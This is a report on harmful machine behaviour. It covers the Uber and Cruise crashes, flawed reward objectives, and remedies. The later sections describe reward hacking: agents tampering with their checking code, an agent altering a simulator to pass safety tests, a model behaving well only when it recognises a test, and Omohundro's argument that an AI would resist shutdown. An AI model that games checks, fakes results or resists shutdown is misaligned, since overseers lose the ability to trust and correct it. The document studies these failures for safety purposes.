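The software assigned no goal to objects labeled "other" because it had no basis for predicting where an unknown object was heading. It treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. This rule is defensible, since many unidentified objects near a road are presumably bins or bushes, and a car that planned for each of them to move into its lane would make little progress. But when the software classified the pedestrian as "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned a path around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

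Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software might still predict a crossing from someone's speed if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Most people beside a road aren't about to step into it, so the omission probably prevented a lot of needless braking. It is unclear how much it mattered in Tempe. In one passage, the NTSB says the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere it describes software that could classify pedestrians away from crosswalks but assigned them no goal. If so, the missing goal had no effect, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the correct label might not have helped if it had come late. If the software had switched to "pedestrian" 2.6 seconds before impact, it would have had no history or goal from which to predict her path.

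The remaining rule concerned braking. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. In that second the software could check the hazard or find another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres for no reason. That was a reasonable worry. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking.

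If the danger remained after the second had passed, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It had no rule for braking hard just to make a collision less severe.

### How the rules combined

Each of these rules depended on another part of the system working well. Path prediction needed stable labels, emergency braking needed an early prediction, and the one-second wait needed an operator who was already watching the road. In Tempe the labels kept changing, so the software took 4.4 seconds to place the woman in the car's path. It then had 1.2 seconds before the collision, and the rule made it wait for one second of that time.

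Removing only the wait would have reduced the impact speed very little. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the wait began. If the brakes had responded then, within Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, they would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and the car would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. If the maximum force had also been available immediately, the impact speed would have been below 20 mph. The limit that kept the ride smooth therefore did about as much damage as the wait that guarded against false alarms, and an engineer who reviewed either rule alone could easily have missed this.

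Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors and came from the company that made the system, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

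After the crash, Uber changed all of the rules described above. Its software now kept an object's history when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point on the road. Uber removed the one-second wait, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. It also found a way to keep Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. This is weak evidence that the software would prevent other accidents, because Uber's engineers knew which one they were trying to prevent. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

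The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than any of these rules, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The rules are relevant to these findings only as part of Uber's risk assessment. The NTSB reasoned that Uber knew its software was unfinished and would fail, so safety depended on whatever else could catch the failures.

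### A fallback in the wrong situation

Cruise's software had a safeguard against object labels that kept changing. After a collision, it treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person, whether or not it had identified the object. A different error still occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

A woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the lane of an approaching driverless Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

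Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why, and included a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The car's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact was. For this collision, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. A side impact led to what Cruise called an outermost lane stop, in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.

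The software calculated the point of impact from the object's last known position. Just before the collision, the woman was lying so low and so close that the lidar sensors could hardly detect her. Only one leg was in view, bent up and out toward the next lane. From this, the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact.

Even then the car had no reason to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the spot where it had stopped, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second later. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, so the rotation of one rear wheel no longer matched that of the others. This mismatch triggered a rule meant to stop a car with a serious malfunction, which ended the dragging.

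The pullover rule had a sensible purpose, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, suspects that public anger over Cruise cars that had stopped and blocked San Francisco's streets also influenced the design. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but the term refers only to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not to the risk of getting there. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it.

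Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) described the defect as attempting a pullover "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". This is almost circular, since it doesn't say when a pullover is desired. The report added that the problem could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles, so the company could not have expected to discover the fault through driving alone. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that the car would have stayed where it was with the update.

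Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting the woman. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But it also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. This is hard to reconcile with its conclusion, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, about two seconds before the car needed to brake.

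Koopman points out that she also entered the car's lane at 0.78 seconds, so a car that reacted instantly could have stopped in time, though no real system reacts instantly. He is more persuasive about the seconds before that. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would cross the car's path. It had no rule for two other road users hitting each other. Because that rule was missing, the car was in a position to hit her, and a misplaced fallback then made her injuries worse.

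All of this evidence came through Cruise. Exponent relied on the company's data, and the published version of its analysis omits many passages. Koopman worked from the same documents and recommends assuming that they show Cruise in the best light. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) adds little. The regulator had been investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, and had counted five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. It closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and Cruise's closure. The recall covered only what the cars did after a collision, so the regulator never fully answered its original question.

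### People as the fallback

When designers can't specify what a machine should do, they often specify that a person will take over. Uber's operators were supposed to watch the road with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. The operator in the Tempe crash had a television programme streaming on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and act.

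The operator's inattention fits research cited by the NTSB from aviation, shipping and industrial control, which found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures. They also get worse as the system improves, because there are fewer failures to see. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode since her training. Almost all of that experience would have taught her that she could look away without anything happening.

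Uber's decisions made this worse. In the autumn of 2017, it reduced the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator also had to log unusual events on a tablet, which required looking away from the road. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, they found operators breaking Uber's phone policy, 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018.

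The handover also gave the operator too little time to react. The one-second wait was meant partly to let her take control, but the car gave no signal when the wait began and alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. According to the research that Exponent reviewed for the Cruise case, attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. So even an alert at the start of the wait would probably have come too late. The handover could work only if the operator noticed the danger before the software did, and in that case she didn't need the wait.

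Cruise's human fallback was a team of remote assistants in Arizona. They connected to the car within five seconds of the collision, but by then it was already dragging the woman. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them before moving, and that Cruise had taken safety drivers out of its cars too soon. He thinks a person on board would have prevented the dragging and might well have prevented the first impact too. The Tempe crash is a reason to doubt the claim about the first impact, because preventing it required someone to be watching the next lane at the right moment. The claim about the dragging is stronger, because even an inattentive driver would notice running over something. The car paused for only a twentieth of a second, so a driver who took two or three seconds to brake could not have prevented the dragging, but could have cut it short, since the car did not come to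 rest until almost nine seconds after the impact. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, nobody would have needed fast reflexes, and the remote assistants could have kept it there.

This suggests that people make a better fallback when the machine can stop safely and wait for them than when they have to interrupt it. Unlike a self-driving car at 45 mph, a software agent can usually wait, and many agents ask their users to approve commands before running them. But approving commands can lead to the same complacency. If an agent's first two hundred requests are harmless, its user will probably approve the next one without reading it, even if the command would delete a live database. Users might answer more carefully if the agent asked only before irreversible commands. Its developers would then have to specify which commands are irreversible, and could leave one out.

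Uber eventually added other safeguards to support the person monitoring the car. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these measures began to address the problem. They also required two employees and a supervisor for every car, which a company could hardly afford in a commercial robotaxi service.

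### Whether the stupidity belongs to the designers

After the death at Baunatal, some people objected that blaming a robot excuses its designers. The same objection applies to both crashes. People at Uber chose the one-second wait, and people at Cruise decided that a car should pull over after a side impact. On this view, calling the car stupid misplaces the blame for rules that people wrote badly.

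The Tempe evidence largely supports the objection. Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to teach them to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Yet its software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk.

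Cruise has a better excuse, because nobody could have listed every way in which a person might end up in front of a car. Koopman quotes Cruise staff calling the expectation that the car should have tracked the woman through the Nissan's impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". He replies that developers' feelings about what is reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering. The software's error after the collision also depended only on a person lying too low for the lidar to see, not on the Nissan, and people can end up on the ground by tripping or fainting. Designers could have asked what the car would do in that case without imagining how the person got there.

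Responsibility may still be hard to assign. Burton and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap", in which someone helps cause an outcome but lacks enough control over it to deserve the blame. At Uber, several people may each have written a defensible rule without knowing how the rules would behave together. But someone decided to test the combination on public roads, and Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to examine it first. The company could have had more control, which makes its lack of control a weaker excuse.

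The objection is mostly right about blame, but "artificial stupidity" is still useful as a description of how the harm came about, because blaming the right people doesn't show what to repair. A new safety manager at Uber would still have had to discover that the software was discarding its record of where the woman had been.

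## Objectives that leave a value out

The cars in Tempe and San Francisco met situations that their rules handled badly. A system can also do harm in a situation its designers expected, because its objective leaves out something people care about. Most objectives leave something out because much of what people care about is hard to measure, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, notes that people care about education but measure test scores, and care about health but measure step counts.

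A rough proxy is often good enough for monitoring something. It becomes less reliable when someone works hard to raise it, because the easiest ways to raise it may not improve the thing it stands for. A school can raise its test scores by teaching better, or by dropping every subject that isn't on the test. Goodhart's law states that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A teacher who drops music knows what the pupils are losing, but a program that learns by trial and error is guided only by the score.

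### The price of a crash

Suppose engineers train a self-driving car by reinforcement learning. They give it one point for every kilometre it drives and take away 100 points for every crash. A parked car scores zero, so driving scores higher than staying parked if the car averages more than 100 km between crashes. A car that crashes every 150 km earns a net 50 points over that distance, so training will favour it over a parked one.

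The crash penalty of 100 treats one crash as equal to 100 km of travel. A penalty of 10,000 would move the break-even point to one crash per 10,000 km, and leaving the penalty out would mean crashes didn't affect the score, so every choice of this seemingly technical setting involves a value judgement. The penalty also affects how cars that do drive are ranked. A car that covers 1,000 km with five crashes scores 500, and one that covers 400 km without a crash scores 400, though most people would rather ride in the second. The objective subtracts the same amount for a scraped bumper as for a dead cyclist, and subtracts nothing for terrifying a passenger.

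### An audit of published objectives

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked whether researchers use objectives this crude. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described the problem the car had to solve, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details from the other papers' authors.

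They devised eight sanity checks. Failing any of these four means the objective is faulty:

- It rewards a way of driving instead of the results people want.
- It ranks two trips in an order that almost everyone would reverse.
- It makes too high a risk worthwhile.
- It has a loophole that a trained car exploits, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress.

The other four are warning signs: the objective omits an outcome people care about, counts one twice, uses numbers chosen by trial and error, or is incompletely described.

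To check the ranking of trips, the researchers estimated the score for a car that arrives safely, one that crashes halfway, and one that never moves. They could do this for nine of the ten objectives. These are five of them:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
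| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Intersection with a clear view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Seven of the nine objectives scored the crash higher than staying parked, though one of the seven was for a racing video game, which should not be judged by the standards of real roads. The CARLA objective gave the car one point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage, the equivalent of 0.02 millimetres of progress. A crash also ended the trip, so the car lost the points it would have earned in the second half, and training still discouraged crashes somewhat. But the car would have lost almost as many points by breaking down at the same spot without hitting anything.

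The last two objectives in the table rank the trips correctly, so the researchers calculated the crash rate at which driving would be no better than staying parked. In the crowd task, the break-even point is about 25 safe trips per crash. Each trip is 40 metres long, so this equals one crash per 1.02 km. (The paper lists the score for crashing as −515.71, but its formula gives about −2,342, and only the second figure produces the paper's break-even point.) The intersection objective breaks even at one crash per 0.11 km.

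For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has a police-recorded collision about once every 2,000 km. Under the strictest of the nine objectives, driving would still score better than staying parked if crashes happened up to 2,000 times as often. They estimated that the same driver crashes one thirty-seventh as often when sober. In the example with one point per kilometre, the crash penalty would have to rise from 100 points to about 75,000 for driving worse than a sober teenager to score below staying parked.

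These figures are rough, because the researchers had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several of the tasks. A break-even point also doesn't predict how a car will drive. All nine objectives gave the highest score to arriving safely, so a well-trained car might crash far less often than its objective allows. The break-even point matters when the car can't be both safe and quick, or when it should refuse to set out, as people do in a snowstorm.

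The designers kept the penalties for crashing low because a car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, and if the penalty is too high it learns to stand still and never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that can already drive a little, or raising the penalty in stages until it reaches its proper value. All eight teams that described their methods instead adjusted the numbers until the car drove acceptably. This can fit an objective to one simulator and one length of training, with unknown effects elsewhere.

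Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. This technique, called reward shaping, speeds up learning. But penalising lane changes can make a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

Writing a better objective is hard even for people who know these traps. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a car for the fraction of its route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway would then score the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the others, and the researchers said they would much rather commute in the second. They also suggested expressing every outcome in money. American regulators already do this for deaths, and in 2020 the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. That figure is also a value judgement,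 but people can look it up and dispute it.

The audited objectives came from research prototypes, and those in commercial robotaxis may be much stricter. The problem has persisted in research. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that designers still gave too little attention to objectives, and noted that the same faults can affect conventional planners, which also optimise an objective. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) again used driving as an example of a task where even carefully chosen proxies fail.

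### A theorem about omitted values

A badly chosen weight at least leaves the crash in the sum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied objectives that leave something out altogether. They described the world as a list of attributes and made these assumptions:

- People are better off whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.
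- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The machine's objective never changes. It counts only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.
- The machine keeps improving its score until it is as close to the maximum as it can get.

So if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that counts, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

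The gains might still outweigh the losses, but the main theorem gives the condition under which they don't. Suppose that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Then for any level of utility, however low, the machine will push people below it, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Conversely, if the condition doesn't hold, some incomplete objective escapes this result.

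One example is a program that recommends content. People value four things about it: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. The company's objective counts only revenue and quality. As the program shifts resources towards them, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5, and then falls. When revenue and quality reach about 7.1, nothing is left for the other two and the total is 14.1, which is lower than at the start. The company's objective rises the whole way, from 2 to 14.1, so a company that checked the results early would have seen both its objective and the total value improving.

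The theorem assumes unlimited optimisation and doesn't cover how long the damage takes. A car's planner has only a few seconds, a brake and a steering wheel, so it can't push the world to extremes. The result is still useful for identifying which omitted values matter, namely those that compete with something the objective includes. If a planner's cost includes delay but not the gap it leaves when passing cyclists, and no fixed rule sets a minimum gap, the car will pass closer whenever doing so saves time.

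Neth objected that the theorem covers only one kind of proxy. Many real ones respond to everything people value but in a simplified way. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, found that such proxies can be disastrous too. One of their examples, from a simpler model, is a railway junction where a program sets two switches for two approaching trains. People rate both trains going straight at 0.9, only one train turning at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which one turns, and both turning, which makes them collide, at 0. If an objective matched people's ratings for the other three settings but gave the collision 1.0, a program that maximised it would crash the trains.

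In that model, if people consider no outcome perfect, a single wrong rating is enough to allow a catastrophe. However, the proof only shows that such an objective exists. Training would produce it only if the one mistake fell in the worst possible place, and the proof doesn't show how likely that is.

### What happens as programs get better

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested flawed objectives on programs of varying ability. They used simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, along with the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they wrote a "true" objective and at least one flawed version. Of the nine flawed versions, four gave something the wrong weight, four measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. The researchers trained neural networks of different sizes on the flawed objectives and scored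 them on the true ones.

In one traffic task, the program controlled cars joining a busy highway from a ramp. The true objective was mainly to keep journeys short, and the flawed one was to keep the average speed high. Small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp and left them there. For example, suppose twenty cars all slow to 90 km/h so that one of them can merge. Their average speed is 90 km/h. If nineteen drive at 100 km/h and one stays stopped on the ramp, the average rises to 95 km/h, but the stopped car never finishes its journey.

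Five of the nine flawed objectives led to worse results on the true objective as the networks grew. In four of the five, the drop came suddenly at a certain size, so someone who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. Comparing the two objectives beforehand wouldn't have helped much either, because they were strongly correlated in most cases. Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compared a program's actions with those of a trusted program, but every detector did about as badly as guessing on at least one task.

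The other four flawed objectives did no such harm. One of them rewarded the Riverraid player for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points in the actual game. However, a few programs found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes exploiting such bugs from exploiting a flawed objective, because the remedy is usually to fix the simulator rather than the objective, but it notes that the two overlap. Researchers call both reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox and colleagues consider these names unfair because the program has done exactly what its objective rewards.

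One of the five harmful cases is debatable. The flawed insulin objective minimised the risk to the patient's health, and the "true" one minimised the patient's expected costs. Larger networks reduced the health risk, but the extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits saved, so the researchers counted this as a failure. They had in mind patients who struggle to afford insulin, but many others would welcome the treatment. Even the true objective in an experiment is something a person wrote down. The researchers also chose the flawed objectives, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real objectives go wrong.

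Language-model agents also exploit flawed objectives. Developers often train them on tasks with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and the check leaves out whether the agent really did the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks with realistic shortcuts. An agent could skip a verification step, infer the answer from information left in the task environment, or tamper with the code that checked its work. DeepSeek-V3 took such shortcuts 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3 by reinforcement learning, took them far more often. This is only one pair of models, but it fits the finding that reinforcement learning made a version of o3 more inclined to please its grader.

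In 72% of the cases where an agent cheated, it gave an explicit rationale in its written reasoning, often presenting the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only when they can find an honest solution. Greater ability may therefore reduce cheating on any given task, but people will also give better models harder tasks, where they may cheat more.

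### Whether most simple objectives cause harm

In 2014 the researcher Steve Omohundro made a much broader claim: "Most simple utility functions will cause harmful behaviour." The quotation comes from *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014), a publisher's summary of his paper. A utility function is what this report calls an objective. Omohundro gave the example of a robot built only to win at chess. It can't win any more games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more resources, by theft if necessary.

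"Most" is hard to test because there is no agreed way to count objectives. The driving audit supports Omohundro up to a point, since seven of nine objectives written by experts ranked a crash above staying parked. But a car that drives recklessly is very different from a robot that fights for its power supply. Ordinary chess programs have had Omohundro's objective for decades and have never resisted being switched off, because their only actions are chess moves and their software does not represent the plug. Harm depends on what a system can do and what information it has, as well as on its objective.

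Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turned this into mathematics. They note that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign and that designers could usually fix them. They then consider a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brings them about. Under certain conditions, the objective is safe only if it carries enough information about what its designer wants:

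information needed ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*

Here *D* grows with the amount of information needed to specify one safe outcome, and *p* is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any single outcome it tried for. When *p* is tiny, the agent needs a long list of safe outcomes, because it probably can't reach any of the first thousand. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the authors guess that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes, which is more information than anyone could supply.

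In their example of a catastrophe, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a reading gets too high. The agent raises the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. The next overload could black out the whole grid. A less capable agent could hardly do this because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

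The basic theorem's weak point is its assumption that knowing one outcome is good provides no information about any other. In reality, someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of equally good outcomes and argue that grouping hardly helps. But they assume that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. If one group were as broad as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in it. Then *p* would be close to 1 and the enormous multiplier would disappear. The result therefore depends heavily on whether human values form such broad groups.

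Omohundro's claim is therefore too strong for most existing machines. It is much more plausible for a highly capable machine that pursues a fixed goal by whatever means work. The theorems support the claim for such a machine, but under assumptions that may not hold.

### Repairing the objective

One remedy, proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), is for the machine to treat the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted and interpret it in light of the conditions the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to cross grass and dirt, and gives it points for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, but she never thinks of lava. A robot that takes this objective literally will drive into lava if that is the shortest way to the target.

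The method assumes that Alice probably chose an objective that works well in the places she planned for:

P(written objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × *V*)

*V* is how good the robot's behaviour in those places would be by the true objective, and β is how skilled the robot should assume Alice to be. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer what she may have wanted from the objective she wrote. There was no lava where Alice tested it, so a true value for lava of −10, 0 or +10 would have led to the same behaviour there, and her objective is not evidence for any one of the three over the others. The robot therefore plans for the worst value, −10, and goes around the lava.

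In simulation, this robot drove into lava much less often than a literal one. Both robots did worse when a classifier first had to label every patch of ground as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot was liable to head for lava that the classifier had mistaken for a target. The other robot had to reason from behaviour planned on the labelled ground, which made it harder to find an objective that fitted that behaviour and to judge how uncertain to be about it. The method also avoids good surprises along with bad ones, so the robot would steer clear of a giant pot of gold. A car that avoided everything unfamiliar would often block the street. The robot must also be able to represent something close to the true objective, and the 2017 version was limited to weighted sums of features.

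Later work relaxed some of these restrictions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any kind of true objective for which the calculation is feasible. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate objective for each environment and infers a common one from them, which should be easier than writing one that works everywhere. All these versions still rely on the designer to recognise good behaviour in the test environments, so if Alice doesn't mind the robot running over flowers there, the robot won't learn that her neighbours do.

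Another remedy is to learn the objective from people's judgements. Developers of language models show people pairs of answers, train a model to predict which one they will choose, and then use its predictions as the reward. This captures preferences that nobody could write as a formula, but the learned reward is also a proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes it as a mixture:

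reward = α × true acceptability + (1 − α) × something irrelevant that people happened to favour

Suppose the reward gives acceptability a weight α of 0.7 and flattery, which is irrelevant, a weight of 0.3. An honest answer with an acceptability of 0.8 scores 0.56. A flattering answer with an acceptability of 0.5 scores 0.35 plus 0.3, or 0.65, so training favours the worse answer. In one of the paper's examples, this kind of training lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward had looked like a good predictor beforehand. Knox and colleagues add that nobody can fully check a learned objective without already knowing the true one, though sanity checks like theirs can catch some faults. *Repairing Reward Functions* combines the two approaches by using people's preferences to correct an objective that a person wrote. Both approaches depend on whose preferences the developers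 collect.

Designers can also use constrained reinforcement learning, in which the program maximises its reward while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) applies this method to a simulated cleaning task. For a car, extra kilometres could then no longer make up for crashes beyond the limit. But a limit of zero would keep every car parked, since no car can rule out a crash, and any other limit is a value judgement like the 100 points. A constraint can also fail if the software misreads the situation. For example, a rule against hitting pedestrians does not protect a person whom the software has labelled "other". A designer who forgot to put something in the objective will probably also forget to write a constraint for it.

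Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered requiring the machine to leave unchanged everything its objective doesn't mention, a constraint that wouldn't need such a list. This works perfectly in their model, because any gain on the proxy is then a real gain. In practice, hardly any useful action leaves everything else unchanged. A moving car, for example, uses energy, makes noise and takes up road space.

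Several researchers would rather limit how hard the machine optimises. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options instead of always taking the best. Developers can also stop training early, or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, some combination of a rough objective and a limited agent does better than having no agent. The proof doesn't establish where to set the limit, and a stricter limit loses more of what the machine could have achieved. In the traffic simulation, the small networks were the ones that let cars merge, but nobody could have known the right size without measuring journey times, which the flawed objective left out.

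The remedy closest to what companies already do is to keep changing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that people can steadily gain from a machine with an incomplete objective if they keep updating the objective to count whatever matters most at the time. Their proof requires that the machine not waste resources, change the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and not interfere with the updates. It also assumes that people can see what is happening to everything they value, including what the objective leaves out, whereas Uber and Cruise changed their software only after someone had been hurt.

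## Opaque decisions and what explanations can show

People can't correct a rule or an objective until they notice that something is wrong with it, and opacity makes problems harder to notice. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which discusses systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three causes of opacity. A company or government may keep the system secret, the reader may lack the technical training to follow it, or the nature and scale of machine learning may prevent even trained readers from understanding it.

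Each obstacle needs a different remedy. Passages are missing from Exponent's published analysis of the San Francisco crash because of secrecy, and a court could order Cruise to hand them over. A judge who can't read program code can appoint an expert to read it. Neither remedy helps much with a trained network, because even a very good engineer with full access couldn't tell why the car braked just by inspecting the network.

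Complexity is a separate problem. A program of ten million lines is too long for anyone to read, but an engineer can pause it at any point and see which rule is running. The NTSB could explain the last seconds before the crash in Tempe almost rule by rule because people at Uber had written those rules.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a person could understand it but lacks the skill or the time, perhaps because its makers retrain it every few weeks. It is opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it. They think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. "In principle" may be too strong, because one of their reasons is that nobody may yet know the mathematics behind a system,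 and that could change.

### Whether opacity causes harm

Umbrello and Yampolskiy hold that opaque designs prevent designers and users from understanding whether a system really embodies their values. Spelled out, the worry is an argument in three steps:

1. If a system is opaque, its designers can't see whether it embodies their values.
2. Designers don't correct faults they can't see.
3. Uncorrected faults do harm.

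Step 1 is too strong, because values show in behaviour as well as in code. For example, measuring the gap a car leaves when passing cyclists shows how much weight it gives to their safety. But some situations, like the one in which Cruise's car dragged a woman along the street, are too rare to come up during testing. A system may also behave differently then.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes how the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This showed that the 0% was misleading, but the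 subtraction only partly solved the problem, so 8% isn't a dependable estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

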